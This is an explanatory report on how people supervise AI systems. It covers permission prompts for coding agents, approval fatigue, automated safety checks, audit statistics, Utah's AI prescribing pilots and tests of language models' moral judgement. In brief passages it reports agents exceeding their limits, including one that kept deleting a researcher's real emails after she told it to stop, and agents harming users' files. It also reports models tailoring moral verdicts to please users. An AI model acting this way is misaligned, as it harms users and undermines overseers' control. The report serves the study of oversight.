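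California's new rules require driverless-car companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. San Francisco officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour in one case. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and a company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave. Twelve people spending a minute on each car could redirect only 24 in that time, so a large operator needs a single command that reaches every car in the zone.

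At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per car, although it had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier. Outsiders would also need to know the rate of requests to tell whether 70 people could cope with another power cut.

### AI agents that ask before acting

An AI agent is a system that can act through tools, for example by running code, sending email or spending money. Many agents ask the user's permission as they work. The user is then in the loop, like the person who responds to a Waymo car's requests for help, but may face hundreds of requests in one session.

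Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project. When the agent proposes a command, the software around it pauses and shows the command to the programmer, who can refuse it, allow it once or, in many products, allow all similar commands from then on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a cautious version of this, in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had to ask before changing any file or running any command.

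*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some agent products that ask the user to approve a whole plan at once, and others that ask only when the agent needs more access than it has. A plan is easier to judge against the user's aim, but the agent may depart from it later.

The wording of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

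### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to do that with a single command.

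Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test how well people catch dangerous commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request to each tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, an effect called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

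An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic has since made it the default for most users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, and Anthropic sells the product. Still, the testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, so even much more motivated people might miss most of them.

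Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Every step, irreversible steps, or watching

Approving every step can work for a short task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. A third left the review to an AI model.

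The group with standing rules saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why these people approved more of the excessive actions, but it does show that fewer requests don't automatically make people more careful with each one.

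Requiring approval only for irreversible steps would cut the number of requests much further. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, a session of 500 actions would produce about four requests, few enough for the user to read properly. An AI model classified the actions, and about half were in software engineering, where saved versions make many mistakes easy to reverse. An agent that handles payments or customer emails would have to ask for approval more often.

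*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate of this kind. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, considering both how much damage an action could do and whether someone could undo it. The gate's weak point is classifying actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup, and nobody can reliably take back a confidential report once it is public. Anthropic says auto mode stopped one of the company's own agents from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. A gate that classified this as an ordinary upload would have allowed it.

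The remaining option is to let the agent work while a person watches and can interrupt. Claude Code users seem to move towards this as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this rise as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), so most interruptions were probably more about getting the work done than preventing harm.

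Watching an agent suits work that a person can follow and reverse. It is a poor safeguard when an action takes a second and can't be undone, or when nothing seems to happen during a 45-minute run. The stop control must also work whatever the agent does. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A model may not follow an instruction given in the conversation, so the software that runs the agent needs its own way to cut off the agent's access.

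For long tasks, the evidence favours asking a person to approve only irreversible or very damaging actions, checking the others automatically, and keeping a working stop control throughout. Having a person approve every step is more defensible when there are few steps and each one matters. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposals

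Mitchell and colleagues think that approval prompts are part of a larger problem, in which supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. An agent's user has to get a task done while also policing the system that does it, so each refusal protects the user but delays the task.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they infer from related research and do not measure in a working product. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could unintentionally reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next error harder to notice.

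Six proposed measures aim to keep human review effective. Developers can add friction at important moments, for example by asking reviewers what assumption an approval rests on. They can also choose more carefully which actions need approval, and present related changes together. Organisations can monitor reviewers, since approvals that get faster while the work gets harder suggest fading attention. They can also train reviewers and have them practise regularly without AI, schedule breaks and rotate staff, and design the role so that nobody approves work they benefit from.

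Breaks and rotations have an advantage over friction because they don't rely on tired people noticing their own fatigue. Separating roles is sound advice for a company but doesn't help someone using an agent to book a holiday. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers who know they are being timed may just wait before clicking. The paper recommends using several measures together but does not test any combination.

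It also answers three opposing views. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. In the evidence from Claude Code, experienced users do change how they supervise, but the testers got worse within a single session. Experience with a product may not prevent that kind of fatigue.

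Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools will solve the problem, but object that explanations and activity logs still need an alert reader, and that no screen design can fix an exhausting shift. Auto mode is a stronger example in favor of better tools because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. It still let through 116 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and the testers caught only six of those. A tired person behind a good automated check may therefore add very little, which supports giving people fewer decisions and more time for each.

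Mitchell and colleagues dispute the last view, that supervision will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has shown such reliability, and that people using the same system can want conflicting things. Organisations also can't count on supervision becoming easier in the meantime, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor.

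## Checking quality by sampling, testing and tracking

An organisation that uses reviewers or automated checks to supervise an AI system needs to find out how many errors they miss. It can audit finished cases, plant test cases among the real ones, compare reviewers' judgements and watch its records for changes. The usual weakness is a small sample, which may contain no errors even when some are getting through.

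### How many cases to audit

In a random audit, a computer picks finished cases by lot and an expert works out the right answer to each. If the system's true error rate is p, the probability that n audited cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves reasonably possible:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A manager who reads 30 files and finds nothing wrong can't rule out an error rate as high as 10%. After 300 files with no errors, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

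Estimating an error rate takes more cases than putting a ceiling on it. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m².

Estimating an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes a sample of about 750 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many. A large platform can check 750 cases and cover only a trivial share of its decisions, but a small clinic may not see that many patients in a year and may as well check every case.

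Both formulas assume that the expert recognises every error. If the expert catches only a share H of wrong outputs (the hit rate), an audit that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ (nH). With a hit rate of 60%, the upper limit after 300 cases with no errors found is 1.7% instead of 1%.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

Organisations mostly learn about errors in the cases that a person examined. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, describe a medical form of this problem, called partial verification. Thyroid nodules are common lumps in a gland in the neck, and most are not cancerous. To confirm a cancer, doctors need tissue or cells, which they mostly take from nodules that already look suspicious. Li and Wang warn that datasets limited to patients with complete test results may leave out the low-risk nodules, which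 matter most for deciding who can avoid a biopsy.

Suppose software assesses 1,000 nodules, of which 100 are cancerous. It flags 200, including 80 of the cancers, and doctors biopsy only those. The hospital then knows only about the cancers the software flagged, so the software seems to catch every cancer when it catches 80%. The other 20 are among the 800 nodules that nobody examined further. A random sample of 200 of these would contain about five cancers, enough to reveal the problem.

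A hospital can't biopsy patients just to audit its software, so it may have to follow them for a few years instead. The Swedish breast-screening trial did this by counting the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. In office work, an auditor can usually reopen the file. Such spot checks show how often the unreviewed decisions are wrong, but the UK regulator doesn't accept them as meaningful human involvement.

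Sampling by risk group makes better use of the auditors' time. Imagine a benefits agency whose software settles 9,000 claims a month and sends 1,000 to caseworkers. A simple random sample of 600 would include only about 60 of the caseworkers' claims. If the agency draws 300 from each group instead, it might find 3 errors among the automated claims (1%) and 30 among the others (10%). It then has to weight each rate by the group's share of all claims:

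0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

Pooling the two samples without weights would give 5.5%, almost three times the correct figure. The rates imply about 90 errors a month among the automated claims and 100 among the rest. An agency that audited only its caseworkers would therefore miss nearly half the errors, even though the error rate is ten times lower for automated claims.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that the organisation places among real cases to test its reviewers. Seeding is useful when the system is rarely wrong. If one output in 50 is wrong, a reviewer must check about 2,500 real cases to see 50 errors.

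A reviewer who catches 30 out of 50 seeded errors has an estimated hit rate of 60%, give or take 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise for ranking reviewers. With 200 seeded errors the margin shrinks to 7 points, so pooling results over several months or across a team helps. The test should also include correct outputs, to measure the false-override rate.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in this way, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was a test, so nobody searches the bag for it. The software also notifies screeners who miss the picture. The tests give the airport a hit rate for each screener and give screeners practice at spotting objects they would otherwise almost never see.

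Such practice may matter because people often overlook rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Seeding many errors may therefore keep reviewers more alert, but it can also raise their measured hit rate above its level in ordinary work.

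Seeded cases also need to look real. If the organisation reuses a small stock of them, or invents errors that are cruder than the system's own, reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. Real errors found in earlier audits make better test cases. The organisation also has to remove each seeded case before any decision on it takes effect, to avoid, for example, sending a rejection letter to a fictitious applicant.

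### When auditors disagree

Auditors make mistakes too, and some cases have no obvious right answer. In an independent double review, two auditors judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers or, ideally, the system's. In the example below, two auditors each judge 100 outputs.

| | Auditor B: acceptable | Auditor B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
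| Auditor A: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 90% of the outputs, but they would often agree by luck, because both call most outputs acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If each auditor labelled outputs at random but still called 90% of them acceptable, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is low because the auditors had difficulty agreeing on which outputs were wrong. They agreed on only five of the 15 that at least one of them thought were wrong.

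Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the two auditors had agreed that 45 outputs were acceptable and 45 were wrong, and had split over the other ten in the same way, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.8. An organisation therefore shouldn't apply one pass mark everywhere. It will learn more from reading the disputed cases. If an auditor misread a file, a third opinion can settle the matter, but if the two auditors understand the policy differently, someone has to clarify it.

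### Why an override rate says little

Many organisations count how often their reviewers override the system, since this needs no audit. But the count mixes good overrides with bad ones. For example, two reviewers might each check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. If one corrects 40 of the errors and spoils 10 correct outputs, while the other corrects 3 and spoils 47, both have an override rate of 5%. But the first leaves 20 errors and the second leaves 94, so the second falls well short of the break-even condition.

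A record of the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision shows what went wrong, and so what might help, once an audit or a later outcome has supplied the right answer.

| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the reviewer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer couldn't recognise the error |
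| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |

Without the first judgement, the second and third rows look identical, but they need different remedies. A reviewer who couldn't recognise the error may need more evidence or expertise, while one who abandoned a correct answer may need more reason to trust their own judgement. In the heart-sound experiment, half the participants recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. Without those records, the experiment couldn't have shown that participants abandoned correct answers.

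But asking reviewers for a first judgement takes time and can change how many errors they catch, as it did in that experiment. An organisation could therefore ask for first judgements only in a random sample of cases.

### Tracking drift and differences between groups

An audit describes only the period it covers, and the system or its inputs may change the following week. The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes automated warnings to supervisors when an important measure leaves its acceptable range. A hospital can watch some measures immediately, such as patients' ages or the share of scans the software flags, because they can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

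If the software normally flags 9% of scans and the hospital does 1,000 a week, chance alone will very rarely push the weekly figure outside a range of about 6% to 12%. A week at 15% needs an explanation, which might be a new scanner, sicker patients or a fault. With limits this wide, a single measure sets off a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. A hospital that tracks 50 separate measures will get one about every seven weeks, so someone needs time to investigate them.

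Even a change of camera can affect a model's accuracy. Li and Wang describe an experiment by Assaad and colleagues in which a model assessed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells twice. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.978 with images from a slide scanner and 0.895 with smartphone photographs. Training the model on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960.

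In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that its staff relied on to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, made by the medical-records company Epic, had been affected by drift: the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

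Staff can notice a large number of false alerts without an audit, but missed cases are harder to see. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the same hospital's records from before the pandemic. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. They could find this only by checking the outcomes of all the patients, including those who had never triggered an alert.

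Detecting differences in error rates between groups takes large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the system is wrong 5% of the time for one group and 10% for another, an organisation has to audit about 430 cases from each. If the smaller group makes up a twentieth of all cases, a simple random audit would need about 8,600 cases to include enough from that group. Sampling each group separately reduces the total to about 860. The organisation should compare error rates as well as approval rates, because two groups can have the same approval rate while the system wrongly refuses far more people in one of them.

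### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses temporary agreements to let companies test AI services that would otherwise conflict with state rules. One such company, Nolla Health, runs a year-long pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose only from pre-approved topical treatments, and that the pilot excludes severe acne.

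Supervision loosens in stages. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician checks a sample each week. The table shows what each stage could detect, assuming for illustration a weekly sample of 30 prescriptions.

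| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Highest error rate that a clean result allows | Chance of including an error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100, before issue | 3% | 63% |
| Next 500 patients | 500, after issue | 0.6% | 99% |
| Later patients, one week | 30, after issue | 10% | 26% |

Having a physician in the loop protects patients in the first stage, but this stage measures the AI only roughly. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If the physician disagreed with 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run disagreement rate could still be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

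The second stage gives a much better estimate, but by then the patients already have their prescriptions. This trade-off seems reasonable for acne creams, since a physician who finds a mistake the next day can usually correct it before it does much harm, but it would be harder to justify for a blood thinner.

Weekly samples would soon reveal a collapse in quality. If a tenth of prescriptions became wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrong prescription about 96% of the time. A slow decline is much harder to detect, because estimating a 2% error rate to within one point would take 25 weeks of samples. Rare harms could go undetected at every stage. If one patient in 2,000 had a severe reaction, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 600 patients in the first two stages did, so the pilot also depends on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

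The clean results would also be weaker evidence about any one group. Nolla's AI works partly from photographs of faces, so its accuracy might vary with skin tone. If 50 of those 600 patients had dark skin, finding no errors among them would still be consistent with an error rate of 6%.

These figures assume that the physicians recognise every error. If they caught only 60% of errors, finding none in the second stage would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1%, instead of 0.6%. Including prescriptions with known errors in the review could measure the share that physicians catch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to validate the pilot's statistics.

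### Results from the earlier renewal pilot

In an earlier Utah pilot that has already produced results, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for physicians to review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000. Physicians then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

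News reports describe these stages differently, and the differences affect how much the pilot can show. According to Fortune (2026), physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate in each category would be 1.2%, whereas 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would mean little more than one patient per drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. If physicians checked 100 of the next 1,000 patients' renewals instead of all of them and found no errors, the upper limit would be 3% rather than 0.3%.

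In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overcautious.

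These percentages mean that the physicians and the AI agreed on about 85% of requests, with a kappa of roughly 0.61. But the physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations using information the AI had gathered, so their judgments were not independent. They might not have known about a side effect that the AI had failed to ask about.

When a physician did not approve a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure can only raise the AI's score, because a renewal that the first physician wrongly approved was never reviewed again. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states without giving figures that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with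 one another. The random sample would also help to test that claim.

The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and one drug has come off the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, a clinician still had to authorise every request at that time, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the clinicians together, but little evidence of how the AI would do alone.

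In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board objected that a renewal can require a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This answers the concern about current patients but leaves open what result would justify moving to the next stage.

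One benchmark in Doctronic's agreement is how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no pass mark. For a third pilot, run by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Both Doctronic's 91% and the more generous 97% would fall short of the first threshold.

Legion's first test allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. A fixed threshold is still useful because it prevents a company from deciding after seeing its results that they were good enough. But it also gives the company's own physicians a reason to agree with the AI, so outside reviewers should check at least some of the cases.

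Once an AI system is changed, earlier results describe a different system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more renewals, because it had often been overcautious. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny it first received. If Doctronic makes the AI more willing to renew, physicians should go back to reviewing the affected kinds of request before renewals are issued.

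### Testing oversight by checklist or by experiment

Regulators also need a way to tell whether an organisation's supervisors are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with the EU AI Act.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that supervisors have been told about automation bias, have had adequate training and have a stop button. This is quick, but an organisation could pass while its reviewers missed most errors. The list could also grow without end, since it might cover anything from the supervisors' qualifications to the maximum length of a shift.

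In an experiment, supervisors monitor the system for a set time while researchers count the errors the supervisors detect and check whether their overrides are right. Researchers can also compare different screens, training or working conditions. But experiments require specialists, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test after updating its software or changing its staff. Some legal aims have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can meet them all at once.

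Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. Small businesses without compliance departments may be unsure whether they are following the law. One solution Langer and colleagues suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if its results are unclear.

However, a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. The physicians in the Pakistan trial would have met a checklist requirement for training, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm, even if the paperwork is in order.

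Such an experiment need not be very large. A test with 200 wrong outputs and 400 correct ones would measure a team's hit rate to within about 7 points and a false-override rate of 5% to within about 2 points. At five minutes a case, that is 50 hours, or five hours each for ten reviewers. A hospital or a large employer could manage this. For small firms, the provider could run one test with reviewers from several customers who use the system in similar ways, though that test might not reflect each firm's workload.

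A third of the outputs in this test would be wrong, far more than most reviewers see in practice, so the test might overstate their hit rate. Spreading the wrong outputs through several months of ordinary work would be more realistic. A regulator could then ask to see the results, and add some seeded cases of its own in case the organisation had chosen easy ones.

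## How well AI systems judge moral and social matters

Many supervised decisions involve moral or social questions, such as whether a joke is a threat or a dismissal is unfair. An organisation can check a radiologist by placing a scan with a known bleed among their cases, but it is harder to find test cases for these questions because everyone must agree on the answer. A common argument for keeping people on such decisions is that AI lacks moral judgement.

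Judging moral and social matters badly could mean reaching poor moral verdicts, changing verdicts for no good reason, or failing to identify which facts in a case matter. A model could have one of these failings without the others. For example, it might list every relevant fact and still contradict itself when someone rewords the question. The evidence is mostly about language models. The newest ones tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from the first half of 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

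### Whether the verdicts are poor

People often rate language models' moral advice highly. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. This shows that readers found the advice convincing, but not that it was right. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher whose research group ran several of the tests described below, warns that length and style often sway such ratings.

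*MoReBench* (2025) used a stricter standard. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and researchers scored the models' analyses against them. According to Lazar, the best models scored about 60 to 70%. No people did the same task, so the scores don't show whether the models did worse than a person would.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which Lazar worked on, made a fairer comparison by having models write marking criteria, as the philosophers had. The models' criteria covered 83 to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' criteria and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations. Ambiguous wording in the human criteria had also lowered the original scores, which rose significantly when the researchers clarified it.

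A longer list of considerations doesn't guarantee a better judgement. An official deciding whether to waive a fine could think of 20 considerations and still give a minor one too much weight. Even so, the claim that recent models generally judge written dilemmas badly has little support.

Models do less well where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' answers with human judgements of real dilemmas. The models matched people when most people agreed, but on disputed dilemmas they missed much of the range of human opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. A prompt that encouraged them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap. Without such a prompt, a reviewer who reads only the model's answer may not realise that people disagree about the case.

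### Whether the verdicts are stable

A verdict shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. They presented each dilemma in two versions, reversing what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing.

In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver to decide, and the model is asked whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the model is asked whether to stop them.

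| "Have the friend kill it?" | "Stop the friend?" | What happens to the deer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in one version, dies in the other | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in one version, suffers in the other | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

The method only checks whether the model's answers favour the same outcome both times, so it doesn't require agreement on whether to kill the deer.

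Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas. An AI model answered them in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences. The researchers kept the 218 dilemmas for which the model consistently favoured opposite outcomes in at least two of these roles. They then tested eight models without assigned roles, allowing only "yes" or "no" answers.

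| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

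A model answering at random would favour the same outcome half the time, so the first three did little or no better than chance. Most of these eight models are small or old. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, showed omission bias in 6 to 25% of dilemmas. They gave contradictory answers in about 15 to 28% of dilemmas when action bias is also counted.

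Models would probably contradict themselves less often in ordinary work, because the researchers chose dilemmas likely to expose omission bias. The eight models' average rate of omission bias was 30% on those dilemmas, but 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones. The test also can't distinguish a model that avoids acting from one that tends to say "no", because doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no".

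When the models reasoned step by step before answering, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%. But action bias rose from 6% to 14%, so total inconsistency fell only from 36% to 28%. Omission bias rose to 40% when the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Prompting a model to reconsider therefore may not make it more consistent.

Omission bias could lead an AI system to treat people differently because their cases start from different defaults. Given the same evidence, a system that reviews suspicious bank accounts might recommend leaving a frozen account frozen and an open one open. People also have this bias. In 1990, Ritov and Baron found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate. Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, but they cite a 2025 study of 13 dilemmas by Cheung and colleagues, in which models showed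 more omission bias than people.

Verdicts can also change with the gender of the person in the case. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and wrote 26 variants of each, changing only details such as the pronoun, name or stated gender. Nine models then classified every sentence as fair or unfair.

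The models tended to favour non-binary people and disfavour men. Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine, was 19.6% more likely to judge third-person sentences about one non-binary person as fair, and 22.9% more likely to judge sentences addressed to a group of men as unfair. Some variants read awkwardly ("They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise"), so the models may have been reacting partly to the wording. An auditor who checked only for bias against women could miss this pattern.

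Some models also adapt their moral judgments to the user. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gabriel Simmons in which models fitted their moral justifications to the political identity suggested in the prompt. Lee and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 on models' tendency to agree with users' stated views. A moderator who asks, "This is harassment, isn't it?" may get agreement and mistake it for an independent second opinion. Asking without revealing a view should reduce the risk. These studies used older models, so they don't show how much newer ones adapt their answers to please users.

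Lazar describes a broader test of whether a model's preferences are coherent. His group took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a statement about saving lives might name more people each time. When asked directly, the models ordered the versions as expected about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared each version with unrelated statements to see whether more desirable versions won more often. The best models scored 70 to 80% for coherence, and a model without the usual training to act as an assistant scored 10%. Chance could account for some of the remaining incoherence, because the researchers made only 20 comparisons per pair.

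### Whether models see which facts matter

Most tests use dilemmas with the irrelevant details already removed. In a real case file, a relevant fact such as a tenant's illness might appear only once, among letters about parking.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this preparation helps. A group of lay people and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, analysed 12 published dilemmas, and 590 assessors then compared pairs of answers. No model did worse than the lay people on any measure, and four did better at identifying the morally relevant facts.

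The researchers then used 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) now did worse than lay people at picking out the relevant facts. None did worse at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

The difference was modest, as the researchers estimated with a statistical model that assessors would still prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selection of facts to the lay person's about 41% of the time. The lay answers also had an advantage, because the researchers used the best of several for each scenario. The scenarios were new as well as cluttered, so the AI models may have lost the benefit of seeing similar dilemmas in training.

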